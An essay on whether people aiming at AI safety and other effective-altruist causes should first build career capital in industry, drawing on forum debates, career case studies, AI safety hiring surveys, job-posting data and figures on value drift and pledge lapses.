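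A product manager who goes on to run a nonprofit would also keep many useful skills. Both jobs involve setting priorities, managing people who disagree and explaining decisions to different audiences, which are the skills Bloom valued most. However, failure is harder to notice at a nonprofit. A product manager can see customers leave, but as 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* points out, a nonprofit can keep going for as long as it tells donors a good story. Because donors pay for the service but don't use it, the new director has to find out separately whether it helps the people who do. A habit of checking results would carry over from industry, but the director would need new ways to check them.

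When a management consultant moves into AI policy, their skills carry over better than their contacts. Consultants and policy advisers both learn unfamiliar subjects quickly and write clear advice for senior people. But on most projects, consultants learn little about how a bill becomes law and don't meet the officials who work on AI.

It may not take long to fill that gap, however. 80,000 Hours describes Rashida Polk, who had been a nurse for eight years when she decided to work on preventing pandemics. She joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and in under two years she was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19 and risky virus research. Her medical knowledge may have helped, but her route suggests that a consultant who already wants to work in policy should apply for a fellowship before spending more years in consulting.

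### The exchange between Ngo and Hutchinson

In 2019, Richard Ngo and Michelle Hutchinson debated the question in the comments on Ngo's post *The career and the community*. Ngo worked in AI safety, and Hutchinson coached people on their careers at 80,000 Hours.

Ngo accepted that a job at an effective altruist organisation teaches exactly the skills that matter for doing good, and that people who are wrong about which skills those are will find out sooner there. But he thought that the most important skills transfer fairly well. In his view, someone who has learned to lead one team can lead most others, and a PhD teaches people how to do research more than it makes them experts on a topic. He called this an assumption that he hadn't justified thoroughly.

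He also believed that almost all the best mentors for most skills were outside the community. A future researcher could look for a professor who cares about supervising well, and a future operations manager could join a startup under a successful founder. He made a similar argument about contacts. Once people know enough members of the community to reach most of the others through a friend, meeting more of them adds little, whereas a contact in government or business may be someone nobody in the community knows yet.

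The point about mentors is weaker now than it was in 2019, at least for AI safety research. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, spent a few months early in his career working with Chris Olah, a leading researcher in that area. 80,000 Hours reports that he learned a lot and later thought he had given too little weight to Olah's mentoring when he took the job. According to Wiblin, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by 2025, seven of whom were working at major AI companies. Ngo's claim may apply better to management and operations, where people with long experience are easier to find in older and larger organisations.

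Hutchinson agreed with Ngo that people should think about their impact over decades, and that most of the best jobs are outside effective altruist organisations, but she disagreed about how broad the preparation should be. Contacts and credentials matter as much as skills, she wrote, but they help most when they are relevant to the work a person ends up doing. She gave the example of Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, after a career in intelligence and national security. She thought that spending those years in consulting or corporate law would have given him prestige and a general network, but that he couldn't then have founded the think tank.

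She therefore advised people interested in policy to choose a top think tank over a consulting firm. The think tank offers nearly as much prestige, and it lets them find out whether policy suits them and meet people they may need later.

Hutchinson suggested comparing two jobs by asking which one you would expect to leave you further ahead, in five to ten years, in a priority path, a career that 80,000 Hours considers especially valuable. She said that broad preparation is sometimes better, but that in her organisation's experience "narrow career capital wins out more often". She gave no figures. She also worried that Ngo's readers would stop applying to effective altruist organisations or turn down their offers. Applying takes little effort, and people can apply for jobs that build career capital at the same time.

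Ngo replied that they disagreed less than it seemed. He had mentioned consulting only as an illustration, and he agreed that a top think tank is a great place to start. But few jobs are that good in so many ways, and new graduates struggle to get them. Most graduates have to choose between a relevant job and one that teaches broader skills.

He worried mainly that the community had trained people too narrowly for whatever it considered important at the time. Politics, for example, had only recently become a recommended career. He thought that if the community had trusted ordinary career advice more five years earlier, it would have had more people in politics and more with useful general experience. But he admitted that this would also have had costs, and he had no strong opinion on whether the benefits were greater.

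Of the wage growth that graduates gain from learning in their first ten years of work, Gathmann and Schönberg attribute about 46% to general experience, 40% to skills useful in similar work and 14% to skills useful only in one occupation. In the published version of their article, *How general is human capital?* (2010), they put the share for skills useful in similar work as high as 52%. Ngo was therefore probably right that people keep most of what they learn, but Hutchinson was right that they keep more if their first job resembles the later one.

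Her test works best for people who already know what they want to do. Adekoya and colleagues' warning that the most general option is probably not the best preparation for any specific path also applies to them. To use her test, people who are still unsure would have to guess both their future career and the community's future priorities, so Ngo's advice suits them better.

### Can a first job in the community teach the most?

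Forum users later argued over whether graduates who want to learn should ever take their first job at an effective altruist organisation. One user had spent three years at an early-stage startup before joining Open Philanthropy, and thought they would have been far worse at the Open Philanthropy job without that experience. The same user thought that graduates deeply involved in the community often overrate jobs within it.

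The same person argued that such a job is sometimes the best place to learn, even though the community offers only a tiny share of all jobs. Jobs at these organisations are more likely than most to come with able and motivated colleagues, or to be in an important field. The community may also be the only place to learn certain skills, because there is no equivalent of Google or McKinsey for someone who wants to recruit and support altruists. The same person advised comparing jobs mainly on what they teach and ignoring whether the employer belongs to the community.

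How much a junior employee learns from direct work depends largely on what they do all day. *There and back again*, written by someone who left the community and later returned, complains that some entry-level staff manage an inbox, order food for the office or even do people's laundry. Such work may teach someone to prioritise tasks but little else. A commenter replied that a role like this can still help someone find out early whether a cause suits them, although it may differ a lot from their later job. By contrast, a junior researcher with a good supervisor gets hard problems and frequent correction.

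Many graduates don't have an offer of either kind. *Maybe let the non-EA world train you*, a 2024 forum post, describes people who live on short grants and online programmes while they try to get into direct work. A three-month grant and a few programmes a year can keep this going indefinitely. The post recommends spending a few years at a stable organisation instead. The case for industry is much stronger when the alternative is a series of short grants and programmes than when it is a job with Olah.

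### Four careers

80,000 Hours illustrates its advice with four careers, which support different conclusions. The clearest case for training in industry first is Kate, who could advance no further at her nonprofit and went back to the corporate sector. But her problem seems to have been a lack of room to move up, which a more senior or faster-growing nonprofit might have offered, so her case doesn't show that nonprofits teach less in general.

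Todd's experience was nearly the opposite. He hadn't come across the idea of career capital when he was deciding whether to found 80,000 Hours. He now thinks that it might have misled him into working in investing instead. He believes he learned more, achieved more and met more interesting people by starting the nonprofit. One reason is that people who do the work itself discover which skills they lack and can learn exactly those. He also thinks that they tend to be more motivated, and that others want to help them succeed.

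This is a good account of how direct work can teach faster. However, Todd was a founder who controlled his own work, so his experience is weak evidence of what a junior post would teach. He also credits luck, since meeting the philosopher Toby Ord as an undergraduate shaped his whole career. And he can only guess what several years in investing would have taught him.

According to 80,000 Hours, Daniel Ziegler knew how to code when he left college and wanted to do AI safety research. Instead of looking for an ordinary software job, he emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to get into the field. He studied intensively for six weeks with a housemate and then joined OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours thinks this sped up his career by at least several years.

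The interview with Wiblin and Harris covers what Ziegler did before the six weeks. He had studied computer science at MIT, where he did research on formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended), according to METR's staff profile, *Daniel Ziegler*. Stanford then accepted him for a PhD in machine learning, although he had almost no experience of it. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he had no research plan of his own that he believed in. He spent a couple of months on small projects, including one at an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, before starting to prepare for OpenAI's interview.

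Ziegler's preparation was very narrow. He and his housemate read one or two papers a day from a list of about fifty that an OpenAI safety researcher had compiled. They tried to reproduce the results of a handful, and Ziegler sometimes coded for 12 hours a day. He received offers from OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another safety organisation.

Ziegler's case is good evidence that a strong programmer doesn't always need an industry job first, but weaker evidence that direct work teaches faster, because he had already learned to program and do research at university. The timing also helped, since some safety teams needed engineers in 2018. Olsson said that the path might be shorter than people think, but added "at least right now, in 2018".

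Bilal Chughtai combined both approaches. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge, started a PhD in cosmology and left after a week. He then took a job to improve his programming, studied machine learning on the side and completed a series of fellowships. The job was probably the one he lists in *About me*, an old version of his website, as scientific software engineer at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. He now works with Nanda at Google DeepMind on understanding the inner workings of AI systems.

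His case supports a modest version of earning to skill. The job taught him something he needed, and it didn't have to be at a famous company. But outsiders can't tell how much the job helped him compared with the fellowships or his own study. Someone with a strong mathematics degree might have got into the same fellowships without the job.

### Why these stories settle so little

Each of these people took only one path, so Kate and Todd can only compare what happened with what they imagine would have happened on the other. Such comparisons can be right, but people may also remember the past in a way that makes sense of where they ended up.

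80,000 Hours also chose the stories to illustrate advice. For each person like Ziegler who got an offer, several others may have studied just as hard for six weeks without getting one. Some programmers who meant to follow Chughtai's route may never have applied for a fellowship, and some founders closed their charities within a year. Readers can't work out the chances of success without knowing how many people tried each path. 80,000 Hours itself says it has worked with many people who felt they learned a lot in consulting, finance or similar jobs and later moved to something more meaningful.

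Neither Ngo nor Hutchinson cited a study that followed comparable people down both paths. Such a study would be hard to do well. Suppose a researcher compared 100 safety researchers who had started in industry with 100 who had gone straight into the field. The industry group would include only people who had left industry for safety work, and they may be unusually determined or successful. This would make starting in industry look better than it is.

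The researcher could instead start with graduates and follow everyone, including those who never returned from industry. But safety organisations make offers to the graduates who impress them most, and many of the rest go into industry because they have no offer. The direct group would probably do better even if both paths taught the same amount. Motivation causes a similar problem, since the most committed graduates may refuse to consider industry.

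The researcher would also need a fair measure of success. Someone who joined a small safety team in 2018 may have become a manager simply because the team grew, while someone equally skilled who joined three years later could easily have a more junior title. Adekoya and colleagues similarly point out that career capital has no common unit, because a contact in government and a talent for programming lead to different opportunities.

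Ngo asked in his post how much worse the sixth-best applicant to Open Philanthropy is than the fifth. If the difference is tiny, a researcher could make a better comparison, between people who narrowly got a first job in direct work and people who narrowly missed one and went into industry. But many who missed out would find other direct work, and no single organisation has enough close decisions to give a clear answer. Several organisations would have to pool their hiring records and track the applicants for at least the five to ten years that Hutchinson's test requires.

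## Do employers in priority causes want industry experience?

Organisations rarely publish records of whom they hired and rejected, but many state their preferences in surveys, interviews and job adverts. Nearly all the recent evidence comes from AI safety, where most advertised jobs ask for some years of relevant work. Whether a job in ordinary industry counts as relevant depends heavily on the role.

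### What do employers ask for?

In 2025, Todd and Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, surveyed 38 people running AI safety organisations. They asked whom the organisations expected to hire, how people could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), several respondents said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, may need only a short course or fellowship on AI to get a job outside technical research. Respondents mentioned startups several times as good places to learn operations, engineering and how to move fast.

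This is close to Bloom's proposal. However, the respondents treated experience and talent as separate ways to qualify, and 80,000 Hours does not report how many held either view.

Job adverts require similar levels of experience. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that most AI-related vacancies were for people with one to four or five to nine years of experience. Few were entry-level or senior, but employers may not advertise senior posts, and they often told 80,000 Hours staff that they would love to hire people with decades of experience. Someone with two years in industry falls into the one-to-four-year group, as does someone who spent those years in direct work, and the adverts don't show which of them employers prefer.

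*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) uses a smaller sample and is less encouraging. It covers 69 jobs open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to early-career applicants, meaning they had a junior title or a stated minimum of two years of experience or less. Another 46% had senior titles, such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years, and the median was four, longer than the detour Bloom recommends.

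The skills that employers want vary by type of organisation. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed adverts for AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff had tagged each with one or more main skills:

| Type of job | Adverts | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
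| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Leadership posts at any organisation | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

More than half of the adverts by public institutions came from the UK AI Security Institute. The tags describe what a job involves but don't show where the successful applicant learned to do it. Still, ordinary companies train large numbers of people in security, software and management, so the AI companies and the leadership posts look like the best targets for someone coming from industry.

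These jobs can attract hundreds of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a post running special projects. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified straight away. Yet some posts stayed empty for months. Application totals exaggerate the competition, since AI tools make it easy to apply, and one recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

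This mismatch also exists outside AI safety. Munis (2026), in *'It feels challenging to break through'*, reports that two-thirds of recruiters in general find it harder than before to find qualified people, while 80% of job seekers feel unprepared to find a job. None of these sources tracked applications to see what experience the successful candidates had, which would be much better evidence than what employers say they want.

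### Why would an employer care about experience?

An experienced person may get more done, need less supervision and be easier to judge. The best evidence on all three comes from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their talent needs, hiring constraints and skill gaps. Its report gives the interviewer's impressions and no statistics.

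AI tools seem to have widened the gap in output between senior and junior engineers. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly and tell it what to change. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later.

Supervision was the bigger worry, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. Organisations short of senior staff therefore look for people who can work almost alone. Suppose a research lead has 12 hours a week for supervision, and a graduate needs six hours but an experienced hire needs three. The lead can take on two graduates or four experienced people. Even if each graduate were just as productive, the team would get twice as much done with the experienced hires. Extra funding doesn't help much at first, because it pays for salaries but doesn't give the lead more hours.

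This explains how an organisation can be short of staff and still turn away able people. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money to spend didn't create more jobs for strong applicants. Barnes answered that many applicants with great credentials lack knowledge of the field or a particular skill, and that organisations find it very hard to absorb new staff. Nick replied that they should then spend more on middle managers and training, noting that technology companies hired fast during the pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. He has a good point, at least for organisations that expect to exist for several years. It also suggests that someone who learned to manage people in industry is especially useful, because they can supervise new staff.

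Industry experience does less to make a person easy to judge. MATS's interviewees put the most trust in having worked with the candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references barely helped, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference from an unknown manager at a software company has the same problem. Bloom did find experienced applicants easier to judge, but had also worked in industry and knew what to look for. By contrast, three organisations in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field.

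Employers have some reason to be careful about industry experience. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled by setting priorities well, being thorough and showing independent judgement.

### Which roles call for industry experience?

Some research engineering jobs nearly require years in industry. MATS distinguishes two kinds of safety work at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Researchers test new safety ideas, and engineers build the successful ones into products. The engineers have to make sure, for example, that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Their work usually requires senior software skills that people develop over several years in industry. But the companies prefer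 to fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems, so an outsider may first have to join another team at the same company.

Industry experience helps research engineers but isn't essential, as Ziegler's route into OpenAI showed. Employers told MATS they wanted people who can navigate a large shared codebase and coordinate with other teams. Engineers at ordinary software companies do both every week, while someone working alone on a research project may do neither.

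A few years in ordinary industry are mostly irrelevant to research leadership roles. Employers want people with research taste who can choose and plan projects without constant guidance. Candidates show this mainly through earlier safety research, ideally done with someone the employer trusts. A published paper on a safety problem will usually count for more than a promotion at a software company.

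Employers most clearly want outside experience for operations and management roles. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review, cites the organisation's own survey and one by a grantmaker, without giving the size of either. In both, organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Todd said that many organisations named operations, including management, hiring and accounting, as one of their biggest gaps. He thought that anyone who had worked in business might have the necessary skills.

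The review sets a higher standard for senior posts. A top candidate might have run operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. Few graduates do this in their first three years of work, so a short time in industry will at best prepare them for a more junior operations job. *Jobs*, a 2026 list of AI safety vacancies, includes a research programme coordinator post for people with one to four years of experience, but also an executive operations assistant post for people with five to nine.

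Senior applicants also need to know about AI safety. A chief operating officer may have to set a budget for an organisation whose leaders think AI could transform the world within a few years, and experience at a normal company doesn't prepare anyone for that. Specialists in areas such as IT or human resources need to know much less. Employers disagree about how to weigh this knowledge against management experience. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience from someone who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Many organisations have therefore trained and promoted their own junior staff instead of hiring managers from outside.

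In some generalist jobs, industry experience is only a bonus. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, advertised a post supporting a senior leader. The post required good judgement and communication skills, but the advert listed experience in operations, product management or consulting under "ideally".

Experience matters for policy jobs, but it needs to be relevant to policy. Respondents to the 2025 survey said one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. MATS's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, such as which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learn much of this only by working in government. Two years as a product manager won't teach it unless the product is heavily regulated. An internship in a congressional office would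 teach more, and a few policy jobs are open to complete beginners. MATS did fewer interviews about policy, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on technical roles.

The evidence on communications is thinner still. Todd told Qureshi that communications, including press work and independent writing, was another huge bottleneck. But only 7% of the adverts in Zurek's data called for outreach skills. Both can be true, since independent writers create their own jobs and an organisation may want a press officer before it has the budget for one. Senior posts probably require experience in media or public relations. The Center for AI Safety wanted a head of public engagement with at least ten years of experience, according to *Jobs*. A beginner can show ability more directly by publishing something that people read.

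### Fellowships, courses and portfolio projects

A fellowship can give employers the evidence about a candidate that an industry CV lacks. The fellow works for several months under an experienced person in the field, who can then tell employers how quickly and independently the fellow worked. MATS's interviewees said this is why fellowships have become such an important source of new staff. Some still found three months too short to tell whether a researcher could work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials designed only for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

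Respondents to the 2025 survey most often recommended much shorter training, the courses run by BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI risk. These ranked ahead of the Talos Fellowship in European AI policy and MATS itself. So outside technical research, someone with useful industry experience may not need another long period of training. Courses also suit people who can't move. In a discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Emily Marais wished for more opportunities that didn't involve relocating for months.

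Survey respondents also strongly advised applicants to show their work in public, for example by writing posts or building useful tools. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to move forward with candidates who have written about AI safety online. Others recommended part-time contracting, which lets an employer see someone's work without committing to a permanent hire. A person can do either while still working in industry.

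But outsiders can't always tell which projects would impress employers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes someone who had worked on products for a decade and kept hearing that they should build something to show initiative. Nobody could tell them what kind of project would count, or with which employers.

### Do employers prefer people they already know?

Many employers in priority causes seem to want industry experience. However, *AI safety is maturing*, which draws on seven interviews and one written reply from organisations in the field, found that four participants most often hired through personal connections, and all but one of the rest implied the same. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, by checking which events a candidate had attended and whether they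 used the right vocabulary. Someone who had spent three years at an ordinary company could do badly on these questions even if they cared just as much about the problem.

Alex Parry, who had spoken to many mid-career professionals, made a stronger claim in the discussion of Nick's post. He thought people with a couple of years in effective altruist jobs could beat candidates who had held much more responsible positions elsewhere. Another career changer, with over 20 years in public health, had heard from several people that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work.

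Employers may have good reasons for this preference. A small organisation can't easily absorb a bad hire, and someone who doesn't share its aims may make poor decisions when nobody is checking. The main disagreement is over how long an outsider takes to catch up. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. A commenter who had run a regional AI safety group doubted that an outsider could learn so quickly without an unusual amount of mentoring, and worried that an organisation could never promote someone who didn't understand its strategy.

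A few individual cases support the more optimistic view. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. The new hire learned enough within weeks and made the organisation far more effective. Another organisation put people without an operations background in charge of operations, then had to correct their work and train them. But the people who collected these stories were trying to move into AI safety themselves, and acknowledged this made them more likely to see a problem.

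### Can anyone plan around what employers say they need?

Employers have an interest in attracting more applicants than they need, because applicants put in most of the time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one job, so that 1,996 of their 2,000 hours lead to no job. Another commenter on Nick's post compared this to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The organisations that publish the research have interests too, since MATS trains researchers and 80,000 Hours runs a job board.

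Coefficient Giving's claim that its "biggest constraint is people, not funding" deserves some scepticism because it appears in the organisation's own recruitment material. Unfilled posts are better evidence. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people in a round than it had planned. That suggests a real shortage, although posts can also stay empty because an employer's standards are unreasonably high.

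What employers need may also change while a person is working in industry. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS's earlier report, drew on 31 interviews in 2024 and described high demand for people who can run many experiments quickly. Employers still wanted such people in late 2025. But most of the technical organisations expected that, within two years, AI would do more of the experiments and people who invent new lines of research would become more valuable. Over two to five years, they expected to need fewer junior technical staff. John Teichman, who did the later interviews, told a reader that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up, though he thought its broad categories were still sound.

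Someone who starts a two-year industry job in December 2026 will be applying for direct work at the end of 2028. If these forecasts are right, an engineer who spends that time learning to write routine code faster may find few openings, while someone who learns to manage people should have better prospects. But the demand for managers depends on AI safety organisations continuing to grow, which 80,000 Hours expects partly because some philanthropists hope to give away tens of billions of dollars in the coming years.

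## How many people come back to direct work?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people who take an industry job as a detour later return to direct work. Researchers have instead measured how many members of the effective altruism community leave it or give less over time. Many of their samples are small groups of acquaintances, and several predate the collapse of FTX in November 2022. The figures give a rough idea of the risk of drifting away, but they can't show whether working in industry adds to it.

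### Why people might not return

Some people lose the motivation to return, which members of the community call value drift. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) illustrates it with Alice, a fictional student based on several real people. Alice gets heavily involved in effective altruism at university, pledges to give 10% of her income and spends a summer at an effective altruist organisation. After a hard year of studying, she lets her local group lapse and starts a relationship with someone who doesn't share her interest in effective altruism. She then takes a consulting job, which she says will give her career capital. She spends her first pay cheques on settling in and saves the next few to cover six months of living costs. She ends up donating little more than 1%. Each decision made sense at the time, and several followed the community's own advice.

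Other people still want to return but can no longer easily afford to. Suppose a graduate takes home $90,000 a year in industry, spends half of it and saves $90,000 in two years, enough to live on for another two. If a mortgage and a child then raise the graduate's spending to $80,000 a year, the same savings last about 13 months. A nonprofit job that pays $65,000 after tax would once have been comfortable, but it now leaves the household $15,000 short every year, which savings can't cover indefinitely.

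The evidence that rising living costs keep people from returning to direct work is anecdotal. Savoie found that life changes, such as moving city, marrying or having children, were a large factor for many of the people who drifted. Those changes could have raised their costs, but they could also have changed their priorities. The barrier also depends on which job the person would move to, since a safety job at a large AI company may pay as well as the one they are leaving.

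People can also change their minds for good reasons. An engineer might conclude that donating does more good than working at a charity, or that the community has chosen the wrong problems. In the comments on a later review of drop-out, David Moss, who helps run the community's regular survey, noted that disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest. Another commenter knew someone who had left because the community encouraged people to work for a company developing advanced AI. If that person was right, their leaving may have done no harm.

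One of Savoie's readers made a similar point about families. A donor who cuts their giving from 50% to 10% after having children may still think the causes matter but consider the children more important. The donor may not regret this, and might not have objected if they had foreseen it.

These explanations are hard to separate. Someone with a large mortgage has a motive to decide that donating is better than direct work. Another reader thought that behaviour usually changes first and values follow, so a person who stays in industry because of the mortgage may come to believe it was the right choice.

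### What did the early samples find?

Savoie looked back at 38 people he had met during his first year in the movement. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by running a group or working for an organisation. He rated the commitment of 16 as roughly equivalent to giving away half their income, which could mean working long hours at a charity, and that of the other 22 as equivalent to giving 10%. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at about the same level.

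However, Savoie thought that about three-quarters of the seven who slipped from the higher level had moved to the lower one, which means only about 2 of the 16 left altogether. The true losses were probably higher, because he included only people he knew well enough to follow and he tended to drift apart from friends who left the movement.

Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, collected several more samples. He counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on paths it considers high-impact. His largest new sample was the attendance list of a 2014 retreat run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement. Several of his colleagues went through the names and checked their own records when unsure.

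| Group | People | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's more committed group | 16 | 5 years | About 2 |
| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, mostly volunteers | 17 | 9 years | 3 |
| Everyone at the 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | About 10 |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 |
| Everyone at the retreat except speakers | 45 | 6 years | About 9 |
| People whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated most highly | About 27 | About 2 years | 0 |

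The people who left the retreat group were mostly newer and less involved to begin with. But the samples are tiny. If the true six-year drop-out rate among people like the speakers were 10%, a group of 24 would still have at most one drop-out nearly 30% of the time.

Hurford, in *EA Survey 2018*, used a much broader sample and got a worse result, estimating that about 60% of members were still involved after four or five years. The estimate compares the 885 people in the 2018 survey who said they had joined by 2014 with the around 1,500 who took the 2014 survey. Matching email addresses across the surveys gave only about 16%, but this method misses people who changed their address. The 60% could be wrong in either direction, because some members who stayed didn't fill in the later survey, and some of the 885 may not have filled in the earlier one.

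Todd combined this evidence with his own judgement to estimate how many people become less involved over five years:

- 10% of those who are highly engaged and have close social ties to the community
- 20% of the 2,000 or so most engaged members
- 30% of enthusiasts without strong social ties
- 40% of people who have pledged to donate but are otherwise not very involved.

He warned that these estimates were not especially robust. In the comments, Matt Lerner pooled the samples and estimated an average five-year drop-out rate of about 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. Todd objected to averaging such different groups. Lerner's estimate of how much engagement matters depended heavily on the model. Engaged people were 21 percentage points less likely to leave in one version and 31 points less likely in another.

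### What has happened since FTX collapsed?

Todd pointed out in 2020 that the effective altruism movement had not yet been through a major scandal, so past data might understate the drop-out rate. After FTX collapsed, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 members between December 2023 and January 2024 (*Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, 2024). They found that 39% were less engaged than a year earlier and 29% were more engaged. Only 4.3% no longer worked on any effective altruist project, and 2.5% had stopped donating.

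These figures probably understate the losses, because people who had left the community were unlikely to answer. About 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "effective altruism" but still promoted its projects or ideas. A researcher who looked only at whether people identified with the movement could mistake some of them for people who had left.

*EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that 84.1% of respondents thought they were likely to still be involved in effective altruism in three years, and the figure was 86% in 2024. But most of the people Savoie spoke to who had drifted away had also once been very confident that they would stay involved. A graduate's confidence that they will return from industry is therefore weak evidence that they will.

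Donation records cover more people over a longer period. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their careers, and lets them record what they give. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, but only about 30% did so five years after pledging. Using people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023, Whitfield fitted this curve to the decline:

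share recording after t years = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

The curve falls to about 36% after two years and then flattens. People who kept recording donations gave roughly the same amount each year, so average donations fell mainly because fewer people recorded any.

The pledge doesn't require people to record their donations, and some give for years without reporting it. To see how common this was, Whitfield surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only about 10% replied, and slightly over half of those said they had donated. Whitfield then surveyed people who hadn't replied, and none of those who answered clearly reported giving to highly effective charities that year. If they were typical, only about 40% of pledgers gave to such charities in 2023. But most of the people who answered the second survey hadn't necessarily given up on donating, since they said they intended to give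 in future or had too little income at the time.

Few people formally withdraw from a giving pledge. Giving What We Can reports that 103 of its 10% pledges ended in 2023 and 2024, while 1,450 people took a new one. Most lapses therefore go unannounced, and someone who abandons a plan to return from industry probably does so just as quietly. In the newest evaluation, *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield (2026) reports that pledgers drop out slightly faster than the organisation had previously estimated, although those who stay give more over time.

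These donors are a poor comparison for people who take an industry job before direct work. Most never said they planned to do direct work, and giving 10% is less demanding than changing careers. Their records are most useful for showing when people lapse, which is mostly in the first few years.

### How large is the risk over a two-year detour?

Todd's estimates cover five years, while Bloom recommended one to three years in industry. If people leave at a constant yearly rate, a five-year rate d converts to a two-year rate like this:

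two-year rate = 1 − (1 − d)^(2/5)

The five-year estimate of 10% for the most integrated people becomes about 4% over two years. The estimates of 20%, 30% and 40% become about 9%, 13% and 18%.

The rate at which people leave is probably not constant. Todd thought people were most likely to leave soon after joining, and guessed that the rate in years five to ten was 50% to 75% of the rate in the first five. Recorded donations fall even more sharply at the start, with about three-quarters of the five-year drop coming in the first two years. If involvement declined in the same way, the four two-year figures would be roughly 8%, 15%, 23% and 30%. These higher figures fit a graduate who has only just discovered effective altruism. Someone who joined as a first-year student and starts an industry job four years later is already past the riskiest period.

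Todd's figures measure how many people stay involved, not how many return to direct work. In his sample from the retreat, he counted people as still involved if they did something as demanding as keeping the 10% pledge. A software engineer who planned to spend two years in industry but stayed for twenty, donating 10% throughout, would count as still involved. Todd's five-year estimates are meant to include people who become less involved, such as someone who gives up on a career in direct work but keeps donating. That part is largely a guess, because he didn't formally count such people at the retreat. The share of people who never return from industry is therefore probably higher than the share who drop out.

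Some people return after a long absence, so the losses are smaller than they look. When an anonymous commenter listed the 17 early team members in 2018, the whereabouts of four were unknown. One of those four later returned to the Centre for Effective Altruism to manage a programme.

### Does industry make people less likely to return?

None of these samples separates people who entered industry from people who went straight into direct work. Without that comparison, the losses can't be attributed to industry, because people in direct work leave too. Michelle Hutchinson, who was on the early team, noted in 2020 that another member had gone from running strategy for the London group to no longer really identifying with the movement. Of 129 people who attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked at effective altruist organisations, about six seemed to have left both that work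 and the community's other activities by the next year. At that rate, around 9% would leave within two years.

People in direct work lose interest too, so a detour through industry should be judged only by how much it adds to that risk. If 13% of people in industry and 9% of those in direct work lose interest within two years, the detour adds four percentage points. The two figures come from different groups, so this gap is only an illustration.

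There is good reason to expect some gap, because a new employee at an ordinary company spends most of the week with people who have never heard of AI safety, and may be promoted for caring about other things. Todd expected friends and colleagues in the movement to be the most important influence on whether people stay. Only one of the 24 retreat speakers dropped out, and 20 were working at effective altruist organisations in 2020, which fits this expectation.

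But social ties may be a sign of commitment rather than its cause. The most committed people go to more events, make more friends there and are more likely to be asked to speak. They would probably have stayed longer even without those friends. Similarly, *EA Survey 2020* found that people in cities with a large effective altruist community were more engaged, but engaged people also move to those cities.

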